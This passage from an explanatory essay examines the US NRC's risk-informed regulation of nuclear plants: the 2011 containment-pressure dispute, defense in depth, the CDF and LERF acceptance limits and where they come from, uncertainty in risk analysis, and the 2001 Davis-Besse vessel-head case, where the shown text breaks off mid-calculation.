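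The staff accepted part of the committee's argument. Borchardt acknowledged that making core cooling depend more on the containment would reduce defense in depth. But he noted that no regulation required the barriers to be independent, and that the pumps at many plants already needed an intact containment because it held their water. Other safety calculations also assumed an intact containment. Inspectors had found corrosion in some containments over the previous 25 years, including holes through steel liners, but the containment had not lost its design function in any of these cases.

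The staff had also analyzed the risk for one type of boiling water reactor, assuming a monthly check for leaks, and found that the credit increased risk very little. The committee considered the study helpful but noted that it omitted earthquakes, fires and operator actions that could affect the pressure.

A hypothetical example shows how the two sides could view the same dependency so differently. Suppose that after a large pipe break, the pumps have a 0.001 probability of failing from causes unrelated to containment pressure, and the containment has a 0.001 probability of a serious leak. If the pumps do not need the extra pressure and these failures are independent, the probability of core damage inside a leaking containment is one in a million. If the pumps do need the pressure, any serious leak stops them, and that probability rises to one in a thousand.

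The dependency has made this combination a thousand times more likely. If large breaks occur once in 100,000 reactor-years, the combination's frequency rises from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. A reviewer who cares about the independence of barriers would object to the thousandfold increase, but one concerned with total risk would consider the new frequency very small.

The staff rejected both of the committee's conditions, mainly on procedural grounds. They said their job was to decide whether a proposal was safe, not whether the licensee could have achieved its aim another way. They could require a risk analysis for an ordinary power increase only if special circumstances cast doubt on adequate protection, and they had found none.

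The committee defended a traditional engineering principle but wanted more risk analysis. The staff were willing to relax the principle but said they had no basis for requiring the plant-specific analysis that would have shown how much it mattered. The committee's conditions seem better suited to the uncertainty, since one generic study that omitted fires and earthquakes could not settle the question for every plant.

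### The 2011 vote and the 2018 text

The Commission sided with the staff by four votes to one in March 2011, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011). The reviews of power increases resumed with new guidance, developed in response to the committee's criticism, on the margins and uncertainties of pump performance. Chairman Gregory Jaczko dissented. He saw too little safety basis for the credit and supported the committee's proposal for plant-specific risk analysis.

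Commissioner George Apostolakis made the main argument for the majority. He said the agency's definition of defense in depth calls for successive measures but does not require them to be independent. The guide refers to a defense-in-depth "philosophy", and he recalled that the staff and the committee added this word after long discussion because some acceptable changes might weaken individual defenses.

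The guide then in force listed both a reasonable balance among the layers and the independence of barriers. Apostolakis thought the committee treated independence as the essence of defense in depth, while he thought the essence was balance. He conceded that if the credit compromised independence as seriously as the committee claimed, the balance would be lost too, but he wrote that "reasonable people may disagree" on that point. Because the text supported different readings, he asked for more precise language, and the Commission directed the staff to provide it.

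Commissioner William Magwood voted with the majority but thought the committee had found gaps in the agency's knowledge. The agency had never comprehensively assessed how older boiling-water containments might leak during earthquakes, fires or operator errors, and he recommended that it do so. His vote makes the decision look more like a judgment that the dependency did not threaten adequate protection than a finding that it was harmless.

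The revision took almost seven years. The staff discussed it at a public meeting in June 2011 (NRC, *Summary of Public Meeting*, 2011) and published a first draft in May 2012, in which the NRC gave the defense-in-depth wording as the reason for the change. Meanwhile, a task force had recommended a regulatory framework that balanced defense in depth with risk, and the NRC commissioners later voted on that proposal. The dispute about pumps also returned in a new reactor design, which the advisory committee's chairman, Stetkar (2014), addressed in his letter *Credit for Containment Accident Pressure*.

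In March 2016 the Commission again told the staff to revise the guide, and a new draft followed in April 2017. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that the draft's list of seven "factors" was too prescriptive, saying that the Commission had directed the staff not to develop a formal agency-wide definition of defense in depth or criteria for its adequacy. The NRC agreed to call the factors "considerations".

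The final text mostly follows the majority's view. The earlier guide said that a change should not degrade the independence of barriers. The 2018 version asks licensees to maintain multiple barriers and not to introduce dependencies that significantly increase the likelihood of failure. The NRC now lists credit for containment pressure among the situations that challenge several barriers at once, and says complete independence is a goal that may not always be achievable.

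The new text is more precise about what a licensee must examine. But it would not have settled the 2011 dispute, because the two sides could still have disagreed about whether the loss of independence was significant.

### A requirement in itself or a response to uncertainty

This dispute stems from two views of defense in depth. On one view, often called structuralist, a plant should have several separate layers regardless of the risk estimates. On the other, called rationalist, extra layers compensate for uncertainty, so engineers should add them where uncertainty is large and can relax them where evidence is strong.

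The main argument for the structuralist view is that independent barriers limit the harm from omissions and errors in a risk estimate, even when no one knows where they are. In the pump example, the 10⁻⁸ figure depends on a leak probability of 0.001. If the true probability were 0.1, perhaps because of an unnoticed form of corrosion, the frequency of core damage inside a leaking containment would be 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. With independent barriers, the same mistake would raise it only to 10⁻⁹.

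In practice, however, this view gives no clear point at which to stop adding layers. A plant could always have one more pump or a stronger containment. Strict independence between layers may also be impossible, as when the containment holds the water that cools the core. And if regulators treat every dependency as equally unacceptable, licensees may spend money on trivial ones instead of larger risks.

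The rationalist view offers a way to set priorities. If engineers have measured a valve's failure rate thousands of times, they need less protection against being wrong about it than about a new design. But people also have to estimate the uncertainty, often with the same models and data. An analyst who has missed a failure mechanism will usually also underestimate how uncertain the result is.

The advisory committee's 2011 position combined the two. The committee treated independence as the normal requirement but would accept an exception if equipment changes were impracticable and a thorough risk assessment showed only a small increase in risk.

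The guide is also a compromise. It keeps defense in depth separate from the limit on risk, but gives risk different weight for different considerations within the principle. For redundancy, independence and diversity, the main test is whether a reduction would significantly increase risk, which is close to the rationalist view. The balance among layers cannot be judged on risk results alone, which is closer to the structuralist view. This division is sensible if the PRA models the affected equipment well. It gives less protection if a loss of redundancy looks harmless only because the PRA omits the failure that the redundant equipment would have handled.

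### Reactors of a different design

A draft guide accompanying the NRC's 2026 proposal to revise its licensing rules says that compliance with 10 CFR Part 50 or Part 52, the agency's main licensing rules for reactors, inherently provides adequate defense in depth. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed, in its July 24 letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), that this is true of large light-water reactors, for which the agency originally wrote Part 50. The committee did not think this was evident for advanced reactors.

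The committee reasoned that the rules reflect the weaknesses of a particular technology. They require plants to prepare for a complete loss of alternating-current power and for a disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically, because experience with light-water reactors showed that both mattered. A reactor that uses a different coolant and has safety systems that work without pumps might have other weaknesses. Analyzing the events in the existing rules would still be worthwhile, but it might not be enough.

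The agency already lets developers of reactors that aren't cooled by ordinary water follow a method called the Licensing Modernization Project. This method requires a separate assessment of defense in depth, even though the applications generally use Part 50 or Part 52. The committee argued that developers who use those rules without the method would appear to need a separate assessment too. It asked the staff to state when complying with the rules is enough and to provide guidance for designs that don't meet those conditions.

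The committee supported the proposed rule overall. The rule still requires adequate defense in depth, but the committee noted that licensees would have little guidance for judging this when they approve their own changes. If nobody separately assesses a new design's defenses at licensing, that could also affect these changes. Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers only light-water reactors, but any similar method that presumes the existing plant has adequate defenses would then start from an unchecked assumption.

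## How large an increase in risk may be

The fourth principle permits only small increases in risk. In the guide, the NRC defines "small" with numerical limits on core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF).

### The acceptance guidelines

The limits apply mainly to the increases a change causes in core damage frequency (ΔCDF) and large early release frequency (ΔLERF). They divide requests into three regions. All figures are per reactor-year.

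| Region | ΔCDF | ΔLERF | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| III (very small increase) | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total CDF or LERF |
| II (small increase) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the licensee can reasonably show that the corresponding total is below 10⁻⁴ for CDF or 10⁻⁵ for LERF |
| I (larger increase) | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

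The risk increases from debris at South Texas were in the lowest region. A change that clearly lowers both frequencies satisfies the fourth principle without any estimate of the plant's total frequencies.

The plant's total risk can matter even when the increase is very small. If there are signs that CDF is considerably above 10⁻⁴, the licensee may have to explain why it should not reduce the risk instead. The signs could come from a partial risk study whose result already exceeds 10⁻⁴, an analysis of margins that finds a possible weakness, or the plant's operating history.

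A change has to satisfy the limits for both CDF and LERF. A licensee whose PRA stops at core damage can estimate LERF with a simplified method, but only if the plant is not close to the limits. The LERF limit is impractical during some shutdown work, when the containment can't hold back a release. The NRC then accepts a stricter limit on total CDF, such as 10⁻⁵. That equals the usual limit on total LERF, which makes sense if any release from a damaged core would escape.

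The licensee compares mean values with the limits, so unlikely but bad values affect the result. Suppose its analysts think there is a 90% chance that a change adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to CDF and a 10% chance that it adds 10⁻⁵. The more likely value is in the lowest region, but the mean is 0.9 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.45 × 10⁻⁶, which is in the middle region.

The NRC calls the lines between regions "intentionally blurry". PRAs are approximate, and the agency wants discretion in close cases, so its review becomes more intensive as a result approaches a boundary. A licensee with a ΔCDF of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ could argue that its change should be treated as if it were in the middle region, because its assumptions were pessimistic or the PRA omits some of the change's benefits. It should also look for harms that the PRA omits, such as extra work for operators.

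This flexibility makes the outcome harder to predict and gives licensees a reason to argue over results just above a limit, though someone at the NRC still has to accept the argument. When a licensee approves its own changes, it must treat the limits as firm, and the NRC's 2026 proposal would set lower limits for such changes.

### A diesel generator out of service

In this invented case, a plant has a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year when both of its diesel generators are available. While one is out of service for repair, the CDF is 8 × 10⁻⁵. The licensee wants permission for 14 more days of repair a year with the reactor running. The extra risk applies only on those days, so

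ΔCDF = (8 × 10⁻⁵ − 2 × 10⁻⁵) × 14/365 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁶

This increase is in the middle region, so the licensee must show that total CDF is below 10⁻⁴. It can do so easily, because CDF would be only 8 × 10⁻⁵ even with the generator out all year. If the licensee asked for five extra days instead, ΔCDF would be about 8 × 10⁻⁷, in the lowest region.

The boundary between the two regions falls at about six days. The risk is only slightly higher at seven days than at six, so it would be odd for the staff to approve a six-day request with little review but study a seven-day one closely. The blurred boundary avoids this, because the NRC expects more detail for a six-day request than for a two-day one.

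If one in ten of the added core-damage accidents leads to a large early release, ΔLERF is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ for 14 days and 8 × 10⁻⁸ for five. Both requests stay in the same regions. But a loss of power could also disable equipment that protects the containment. If one in five of these accidents led to a large early release, ΔLERF for the five-day request would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the middle region. The licensee would then need to show that total LERF is below 10⁻⁵, even though ΔCDF would still be very small.

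A yearly average also doesn't show how high the risk rises on a given day. One extra day at a CDF of 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ would add the same 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ as the 14 days in the example. The NRC has a separate guide, Regulatory Guide 1.177, for changes to repair times and test intervals. The ΔCDF of one request doesn't show how many others the licensee has made. Three successive requests for five days each would all fall in the lowest region, which is one reason the NRC expects the decision process to track cumulative changes.

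### From the safety goals to the limits on total risk

The 1986 policy statement contains two health objectives. For an average person near the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

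NRC staff derived limits on LERF and CDF from these objectives in an appendix to the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007). White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, reworks the calculation for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors. If LERFᵢ is the frequency of one type of large early release, and pᵢ is the probability that such a release kills a given person nearby, then

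Individual risk of early death = Σᵢ LERFᵢ × pᵢ

The staff replaced this sum with a single worst-case release, in which the containment fails early and people have no time to evacuate. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The risk of accidental death in the United States is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year.
2. The health objective is 0.1 percent of that, or 5 × 10⁻⁷.
3. In a risk assessment of the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, the worst-case early release has about a 0.03 probability of killing a given person nearby.
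4. The highest acceptable LERF is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.03 = 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.
5. The staff rounded this down to 10⁻⁵.

The limit on CDF comes from the cancer objective. This time the staff assumed that every core-damage accident leads to a large release, but that people have evacuated by then, so the release causes only cancers:

1. The risk of death from cancer is about 2 × 10⁻³ per person per year.
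2. The health objective is 0.1 percent of that, or 2 × 10⁻⁶.
3. In the Surry assessment, the worst such release has a 0.004 probability of causing a fatal cancer in a given person within 10 miles.
4. The highest acceptable CDF is 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.004 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.
5. The staff rounded this down to 10⁻⁴.

The 2007 report came nine years after the first version of the guide, which was already based on objectives derived from the safety goals. White dates the staff's work on the CDF limit to the late 1980s and early 1990s. The published calculation is therefore good evidence that the limits are consistent with the goals, but weaker evidence of how the NRC chose them.

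### Where judgment enters

The largest judgment is the 0.1 percent figure, a policy choice about how much risk nuclear power may add to people's lives. If the Commission had chosen 1 percent, both calculated limits would be ten times higher.

The death rates also involve choices. The accident figure dates from the mid-1970s, when motor vehicles accounted for about half of it. White finds that the rate rose from 5 × 10⁻⁴ in 2016 to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ in 2022, mostly because of drug overdoses. If the NRC counted overdoses as accidents to which people are generally exposed, the LERF calculation would give 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵. It would be strange to permit more reactor accidents because more people die of overdoses, and White doubts that overdoses belong in the total.

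The cancer death rate, by contrast, has fallen, to about 1.4 × 10⁻³ per person per year in 2022. With that rate, the CDF calculation gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. The new figures would not change either limit if the staff again rounded down to a power of ten.

An average rate also conceals differences between groups. In 2022 the cancer death rate was 1.78 × 10⁻³ in Mississippi but only 9.15 × 10⁻⁴ among Asian and Pacific Islander Americans. White considers a baseline of 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻³ conservative because it bounds all groups. That seems backwards, since a higher baseline allows more risk from the reactor. The cautious choice would be the lowest group's rate, which would give a CDF limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. Rounding brought the adopted limit down to 10⁻⁴, which is stricter still, so it protects these groups despite the high baseline.

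Basing both limits on Surry's worst case makes them stricter. The release used to set the LERF limit contributed 8% of Surry's estimated risk of early death, and the one used to set the CDF limit contributed about 0.2% of its cancer risk. White lists seven types of release that account for 93% of Surry's early-death risk. The probability that one of these releases kills a given person nearby, averaged by frequency, is about 0.011, which would give a LERF limit of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The worst-case assumption and the rounding together make the adopted LERF limit about four times as strict as one based on this average.

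But the figures are for one plant, and the probability of early death depends on how quickly a release happens and how quickly people can leave, which both vary from site to site. White expects data from other plants would produce different limits. A licensee can compare its plant directly with the health objectives instead of using CDF and LERF, but the NRC would then also examine its methods for estimating deaths.

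This arithmetic gives 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ for a plant's total CDF and LERF, but it doesn't determine the limits on ΔCDF and ΔLERF. The table allows a single change to add up to a tenth of the total figures, or up to a hundredth without a calculation of the total. These fractions reflect a judgment about how much of the total any one change should use up. Limits of 5 or 20 percent would be equally compatible with the safety goals.

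### Offsetting an increase with a decrease

Since 1998 the NRC has let a licensee combine several changes in one request, so a reduction in risk from one can offset an increase from another. The agency compares the net effect with the limits in the table. If any of the changes increases risk, the licensee must calculate the contribution of each and address its uncertainty. If every change reduces risk, a qualitative argument may be enough.

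For example, the licensee that wants 14 more days for generator repair could also install a connection for a portable generator. If the connection lowers CDF by 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, the net change is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ − 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ = −2 × 10⁻⁷, which moves the request from the middle region to a net decrease. The two changes are closely related because both affect accidents in which the plant loses electrical power.

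The changes in a combined request should normally be related, for example by affecting the same system, safety function or group of accident sequences, or by being of the same kind, such as several changes to repair times. The NRC can accept unrelated changes, but under its 2002 manual, reviewers should study in detail how the changes relate to each other and how the PRA models them. The net change in risk depends on that modeling, as the NRC also warns licensees in the guide.

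A favorable total does not excuse every trade. Under the NRC's rules for requests that include an increase:

- The request should not increase the risk from accident sequences that are already significant.
- It should not turn a minor contributor to risk into a significant one.
- It should not create significant new sequences or combinations of failures.
- It should not trade more risk from likely events for less risk from unlikely ones, even if both involve the same safety function.

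The NRC's example of the last kind is a trade between steam generator tube ruptures, which are among the more likely events, and earthquakes. The licensee in the diesel example could not offset its longer repairs by strengthening a water tank against earthquakes, even if this also lowered CDF by 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

This restriction has a good reason behind it, because analysts know one of the two risks better than the other. They often treat less important hazards more pessimistically than the rest of the plant. If that pessimism had led them to overestimate the benefit of the stronger tank tenfold, the tank would lower CDF by only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The combined request would then add about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to CDF, although the licensee had presented it as a reduction. With the portable generator, both changes depend partly on the same estimate of how often the plant loses grid power, so an error in that estimate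 affects both.

However, a licensee that could substantially reduce earthquake risk at low cost has less incentive to do so if the restriction prevents it from using the reduction to justify a change elsewhere. The NRC also expects combined requests to have a safety benefit, such as simpler operation or more attention to the most important equipment. If a licensee later alters one part of an approved combination, it has to check whether the remaining parts are still acceptable. For instance, it could not keep the longer repairs and remove the connection for the portable generator without this check.

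### The same increment at a safer plant

The limits on ΔCDF are the same for an old plant and a much safer new one. Suppose the old plant has a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the new one has a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A change that adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ raises the old plant's CDF by less than 2 percent but nearly triples the new plant's, yet it falls in the lowest region for both. An increase of 9 × 10⁻⁶ would make core damage 19 times as likely at the new plant, and the NRC could still consider it because the total would be below 10⁻⁴.

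One argument for fixed limits is that the same increase in CDF adds the same chance of an accident for people living near either plant. If the limit were 10 percent of the existing CDF, the old plant could add 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the new one only 5 × 10⁻⁸. The more dangerous plant would be allowed an increase a hundred times as large, and a licensee that paid for extra safety would face a tighter limit as a result.

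This is persuasive if the question is how much harm one change is likely to do. But people may have accepted a new reactor partly because of its low risk, and fixed increments do little to preserve that advantage. A very low CDF estimate is also more prone to error, because a hazard the analysts missed could easily add more risk than everything they counted.

The NRC applies different measures while licensing a new reactor design under Part 52 of its rules. The objectives are a CDF below 10⁻⁴, a large release frequency below 10⁻⁶ and a probability below 0.1 that the containment fails if the core is damaged. Large release frequency includes late releases as well as early ones. The plant has to switch to the CDF and LERF limits for older plants by the time the operator first loads fuel. A single change after that could add almost 10⁻⁶ to LERF, which is about equal to the design-stage objective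 for all large releases.

After the switch, these plants must still meet a separate requirement that, in the more likely severe accidents, the containment remain a reliable, leaktight barrier for about 24 hours after core damage begins and then continue to prevent an uncontrolled release. This protects one of the main advantages of a newer design, but the operator can still raise the plant's low CDF in small steps as long as it meets the other principles.

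### Why allow any increase

The people who bear even a small increase in risk are often not the people who benefit from it. A licensee that tests a valve less often saves money, while people living near the plant face a slightly higher risk of an accident.

The added risk to any one neighbor is tiny. The NRC staff used Surry's worst case to get a probability of 0.004 that a core-damage accident would cause a fatal cancer in a person nearby. If that probability applied to every such accident, a change that adds 10⁻⁶ per year to CDF would raise that person's risk by 4 × 10⁻⁹ per year, or one in 250 million. The risk of dying from cancer in a given year is about one in 700.

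A rule against all increases would also make old requirements hard to correct. Almost any longer test interval or repair time raises an estimated failure probability, even if the test exposes workers to radiation or keeps staff from more useful work. Under such a rule, the South Texas licensee could not have left insulation in place to spare its workers radiation exposure unless it offset the added risk elsewhere.

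A less extreme rule would allow an increase only as part of a combined request that did not raise risk overall. The plant's neighbors would then never have to accept more estimated risk. But licensees would have to offset even the smallest increase, and some would probably do so by refining the PRA until a reduction appeared. The NRC instead asks that the benefits be in proportion to the increase.

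A disagreement about fairness remains, because the benefits can include the licensee's own savings, and the guide does not require the licensee to share them with anyone nearby. People who believe that a company should never impose additional risk for its own profit will object even to a figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹, but anyone who accepts such trades in other industries will find it hard to explain why this one is unacceptable.

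The risk to one neighbor also understates the risk that the country as a whole accepts. If each of 100 reactors added 10⁻⁶ per year to its CDF, the country would have one extra core-damage accident every 10,000 years on average. Such an accident would still be rare, but it would affect far more people than it killed.

### Contaminated land and accidents at several reactors

Neither CDF nor LERF measures how much land an accident would make uninhabitable. An effective evacuation can prevent most early deaths, but the people who left may be unable to return for years.

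A change could therefore make serious contamination more likely without exceeding either limit. Suppose a plant has a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a LERF of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁶ for large releases after evacuation. The licensee removes equipment that cools the containment in the days after core damage, which doubles the frequency of these late releases. The frequency of all large releases rises from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. But ΔCDF is zero because the core is no more likely to melt, and ΔLERF is zero because the extra releases are late.

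The limits also apply to each reactor separately, while many sites have two or more. If one reactor has a LERF of 10⁻⁵, a person nearby has a yearly risk of early death of 10⁻⁵ × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the staff's worst-case assumption. Two such reactors give 6 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the health objective of 5 × 10⁻⁷. One event can also damage several reactors, as in 2011, when three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan melted down after an earthquake and tsunami. A per-reactor frequency is the same whether three accidents happen separately or in the same week, when one emergency staff must deal with all of them.

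The limits do give some indirect protection against land contamination, because a reactor core can contaminate the surrounding land only if it is damaged first, and a low CDF means that core damage is rare. Other principles could also stop the change in the example, since removing containment cooling would weaken one layer of defense in depth. CDF and LERF are also easier to calculate than effects outside the plant, which White thinks may be impractical to calculate continuously at every plant.

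A limit on how often an accident happens does not establish whether its consequences are acceptable. An accident once in 10,000 years might be tolerable if it contaminated a few farms but not if it forced a city to evacuate, and the core damage frequency (CDF) would be the same in both cases. For harms such as contamination and evacuation, the NRC has to rely on defense in depth and the reviewers' judgment.

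The NRC has begun work on broader measures. Its draft guide *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), released for comment in August, describes acceptable ways to develop them. But a comprehensive metric need not cover every kind of harm. When the Commission voted on an earlier draft of a licensing rule for new reactors, it rejected a staff proposal to make the health objectives a licensing requirement. According to White, Commissioner Wright wanted applicants to define their own metric instead, which could include, for example, the health objectives, CDF, LERF and large release frequency. An applicant could follow that approach and still have no measure of contaminated land.

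## Uncertainty and the integrated decision

A licensee can compare its ΔCDF with the NRC's limits only if the estimate is good enough. In the 2018 guide, the NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Analysts may not know the right values to enter in the PRA (parameter uncertainty), may disagree about how some part of the plant would behave (model uncertainty), or may have left something out (completeness uncertainty).

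### Parameter uncertainty

A PRA contains estimates of how often the plant loses grid power, how often a generator fails to start and how often operators make a particular mistake. Analysts rarely know these rates exactly, so they give each one a probability distribution, which shows how likely they think each possible value is. Software combines these distributions into one for CDF, and the licensee compares the mean of that distribution with the limits.

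The mean can be well above the median. For the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, for example, a national laboratory's risk model gave a median CDF of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year but a mean of 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. These figures come from *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Analysts can still get the mean wrong when two components share the same uncertain failure probability. Suppose a plant has two generators of the same model. The analysts think there is a 90% chance that this model fails once in 100 starts and a 10% chance that it fails 11 times in 100. The mean failure probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02, and squaring it gives 0.0004 as the probability that both fail. That is too low, because if the model is unreliable, both generators are. The correct mean is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.11² = 0.0013, more than three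 times as high.

This error is separate from common-cause failure, because the machines in the example fail independently. The NRC expects licensees to correct for the error unless they can show that it doesn't matter, for instance because few of the main accident sequences use the same estimate more than once.

### Model uncertainty

The pumps that circulate coolant through a pressurized water reactor have seals to prevent leaks. The seals need cooling, and engineers have disagreed about how they would behave without it. More data on generators or the grid would not settle that question.

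In the earlier blackout example, the crew had a 0.05 probability of failing to restore power in time. Suppose that figure assumes the seals hold. If they leaked badly, the crew would have less time, and the probability of failure might be 0.2. The frequency of the sequence would then rise from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Allowing longer generator repairs would add 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 4 × 10⁻⁷, which would no longer count as a very small increase.

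This calculation is a simple sensitivity study, in which analysts change an assumption and see whether the result changes. The NRC expects licensees to do such a study, or give a reasoned argument, for each assumption that could affect the decision. The result should generally stay in the same region of the limits. If it doesn't, the licensee can look for a compensatory measure or monitor the equipment more closely.

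Analysts can also give each competing model a probability, as they often do for earthquakes, and average the results. But those probabilities are subjective, so the NRC still wants to know how much the choice of model matters.

Licensees have to test only reasonable alternatives to their assumptions. An alternative counts as reasonable only if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace. Without such a rule, a reviewer could ask for new calculations indefinitely. But the rule gives little protection when most specialists share a mistaken assumption.

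A licensee can sometimes avoid the disagreement by assuming the worst, as South Texas did with breaks that exceeded its strainer test. This is called a bounding estimate, and it works well if the result is still small.

### Completeness uncertainty

Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the PRA omits. The size of an omitted risk is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to estimate because nobody has analyzed it.

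Sometimes a method exists but the licensee hasn't applied it. Many PRAs leave out certain external hazards, or the periods when the reactor is shut down or at low power. The licensee can then do one of the following:

- extend the PRA;
- make a bounding estimate of the missing risk;
- show that the change does not affect the missing risk, or that the missing risk is too small to alter the decision;
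- apply stricter limits to the risks it has calculated;
- redesign the change so that it does not affect the part of the plant's operation that the PRA omits.

If a PRA does not cover shutdown, the licensee could limit its request to periods when the reactor is running. Limiting the request this way is attractive because nobody has to estimate the missing risk, but it only works if the licensee knows what the PRA leaves out.

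In other cases there is no method. For example, the NRC acknowledges that PRAs cannot explicitly assess how an organization's performance affects risk. Managers who put off repairs or discourage questions could make many components less reliable at once. Some of the effect will appear in the plant's failure records, but probably only after the equipment has deteriorated.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi shows how much an omission can matter. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. The tsunami then flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. An analyst who considered only breakdowns inside the plant would have had no reason to expect so many machines to fail at once. The plant's designers had considered tsunamis but assumed a much smaller one, so part of the error was underestimating a known hazard.

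Suppose a PRA gives a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year but omits flooding. If a severe flood occurs once in 2,000 years and leads to core damage one time in five, flooding adds 0.0005 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, five times as much as everything in the model. Refining the estimates of the generators' failure rates would not reveal this omission.

### Standards and peer review

The NRC judges whether a PRA is acceptable for a particular request by its scope, level of detail, technical soundness, and how closely it matches the plant as built and run. A licensee that relies heavily on risk results has to do more to show that its PRA is acceptable than a licensee whose case rests mainly on traditional engineering.

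In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC endorses a standard for PRAs written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. The standard has several levels, called capability categories, that require increasing detail, realism and plant-specific data. The NRC generally accepts Category II, which represents current good practice, but may accept less or require more for a given part of the PRA.

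Independent analysts review the PRA against the standard. The licensee explains to the NRC how it has dealt with any open findings, either by changing the PRA or by showing why the findings don't affect the request. NRC staff can then concentrate on the parts of the PRA that matter to the decision.

If a hazard could change the decision and an endorsed standard covers it, the NRC expects the licensee to analyze that hazard with a PRA that meets the standard. But in 2018 the endorsed standard covered only reactors at power. Standards for shutdown and low power were still under development, so licensees had less formal guidance for those conditions.

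Peer review is good for finding arithmetic errors, outdated plant data and misapplied methods. It is less likely to find a hazard that the whole profession has overlooked, because reviewers have similar training and check the work against a standard their profession wrote. This is one reason the NRC does not decide a request on the basis of an acceptable PRA alone.

### Combining the evidence

The NRC weighs the evidence on all five principles together, a process it calls integrated decision-making. In its words, "None of the individual analyses is sufficient in and of itself."

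Neither the licensee nor the staff has to combine this evidence by formula. A good formula seems hard to devise, since a weaker containment and a ΔCDF of 10⁻⁶ have no common unit. A formula might also let a licensee offset the loss of a whole layer of protection with a low enough risk estimate.

The drawback is that two reviewers with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule. An outsider can check their reasoning only if the reviewers write it down, and the guide requires clear documentation of the evidence.

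When a risk estimate is near or slightly above a limit, the proposed change gets a closer review. The licensee should explain what contributes most to the risk and how realistically it modeled those contributors. It should also cover the effect of earlier changes, the burden on operators, the plant's inspection record, and whether the licensee could achieve the same purpose with less added risk.

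A licensee that lacks confidence in its analysis can also limit the change. For example, if it wants to relax requirements on equipment that matters little to safety, it can keep the requirements for every component whose importance is uncertain.

### Davis-Besse in 2001

The NRC's handling of Davis-Besse is a hard test of this approach. FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, wanted to postpone an inspection for cracks. The NRC used the five principles to help decide, although it had written them for license changes, and let the plant keep running. Workers later found that acid had eaten through most of the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

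The lid, or vessel head, was six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining. Vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it and held the machinery that moved the control rods. In early 2001, inspectors found cracks in the nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Cracks that ran around a nozzle were the main concern, because they could cause the nozzle to break off, leaving a hole through which coolant would escape.

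The coolant also contained boric acid, which can corrode carbon steel. In 1993 the industry had concluded that nozzle leaks were unlikely to badly corrode a vessel head because workers would find the leaks first, and the NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an overview of the event.

The main dates are as follows:

- On August 3, 2001, the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify a later date. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002.
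- In mid-September, NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five principles.
- On November 21, the staff sent the Commission a draft order to shut the plant down.
- In the last days of November, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16 and take other precautions. NRC managers and staff met on November 28 and accepted the new date.
- On February 16, 2002, the plant shut down.
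- On March 7, FirstEnergy discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Only the lining, about 0.2 inches thick at that point, was holding back the coolant, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking.
- In December 2002, the NRC sent FirstEnergy the written basis for its decision, a year after it had accepted the delay.

If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown. The NRC did not let the plant restart until March 2004.

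### The risk estimate

The NRC estimated how likely a nozzle was to break off and cause core damage during the extra seven weeks. GAO's consultants, three nuclear engineering professors, later tried to reconstruct the calculation:

1. Five similar plants had found 16 leaking nozzles in an estimated 15 reactor-years, or about 1.1 per reactor-year.
2. From this and from estimates of how cracks grow, FirstEnergy calculated that a nozzle would break off 0.00258 times a year.
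3. The NRC gave FirstEnergy no credit for earlier inspections that might have found cracks, which raised the figure to 0.034. The staff then lowered it to 0.02, as a best estimate of how the metal would behave.
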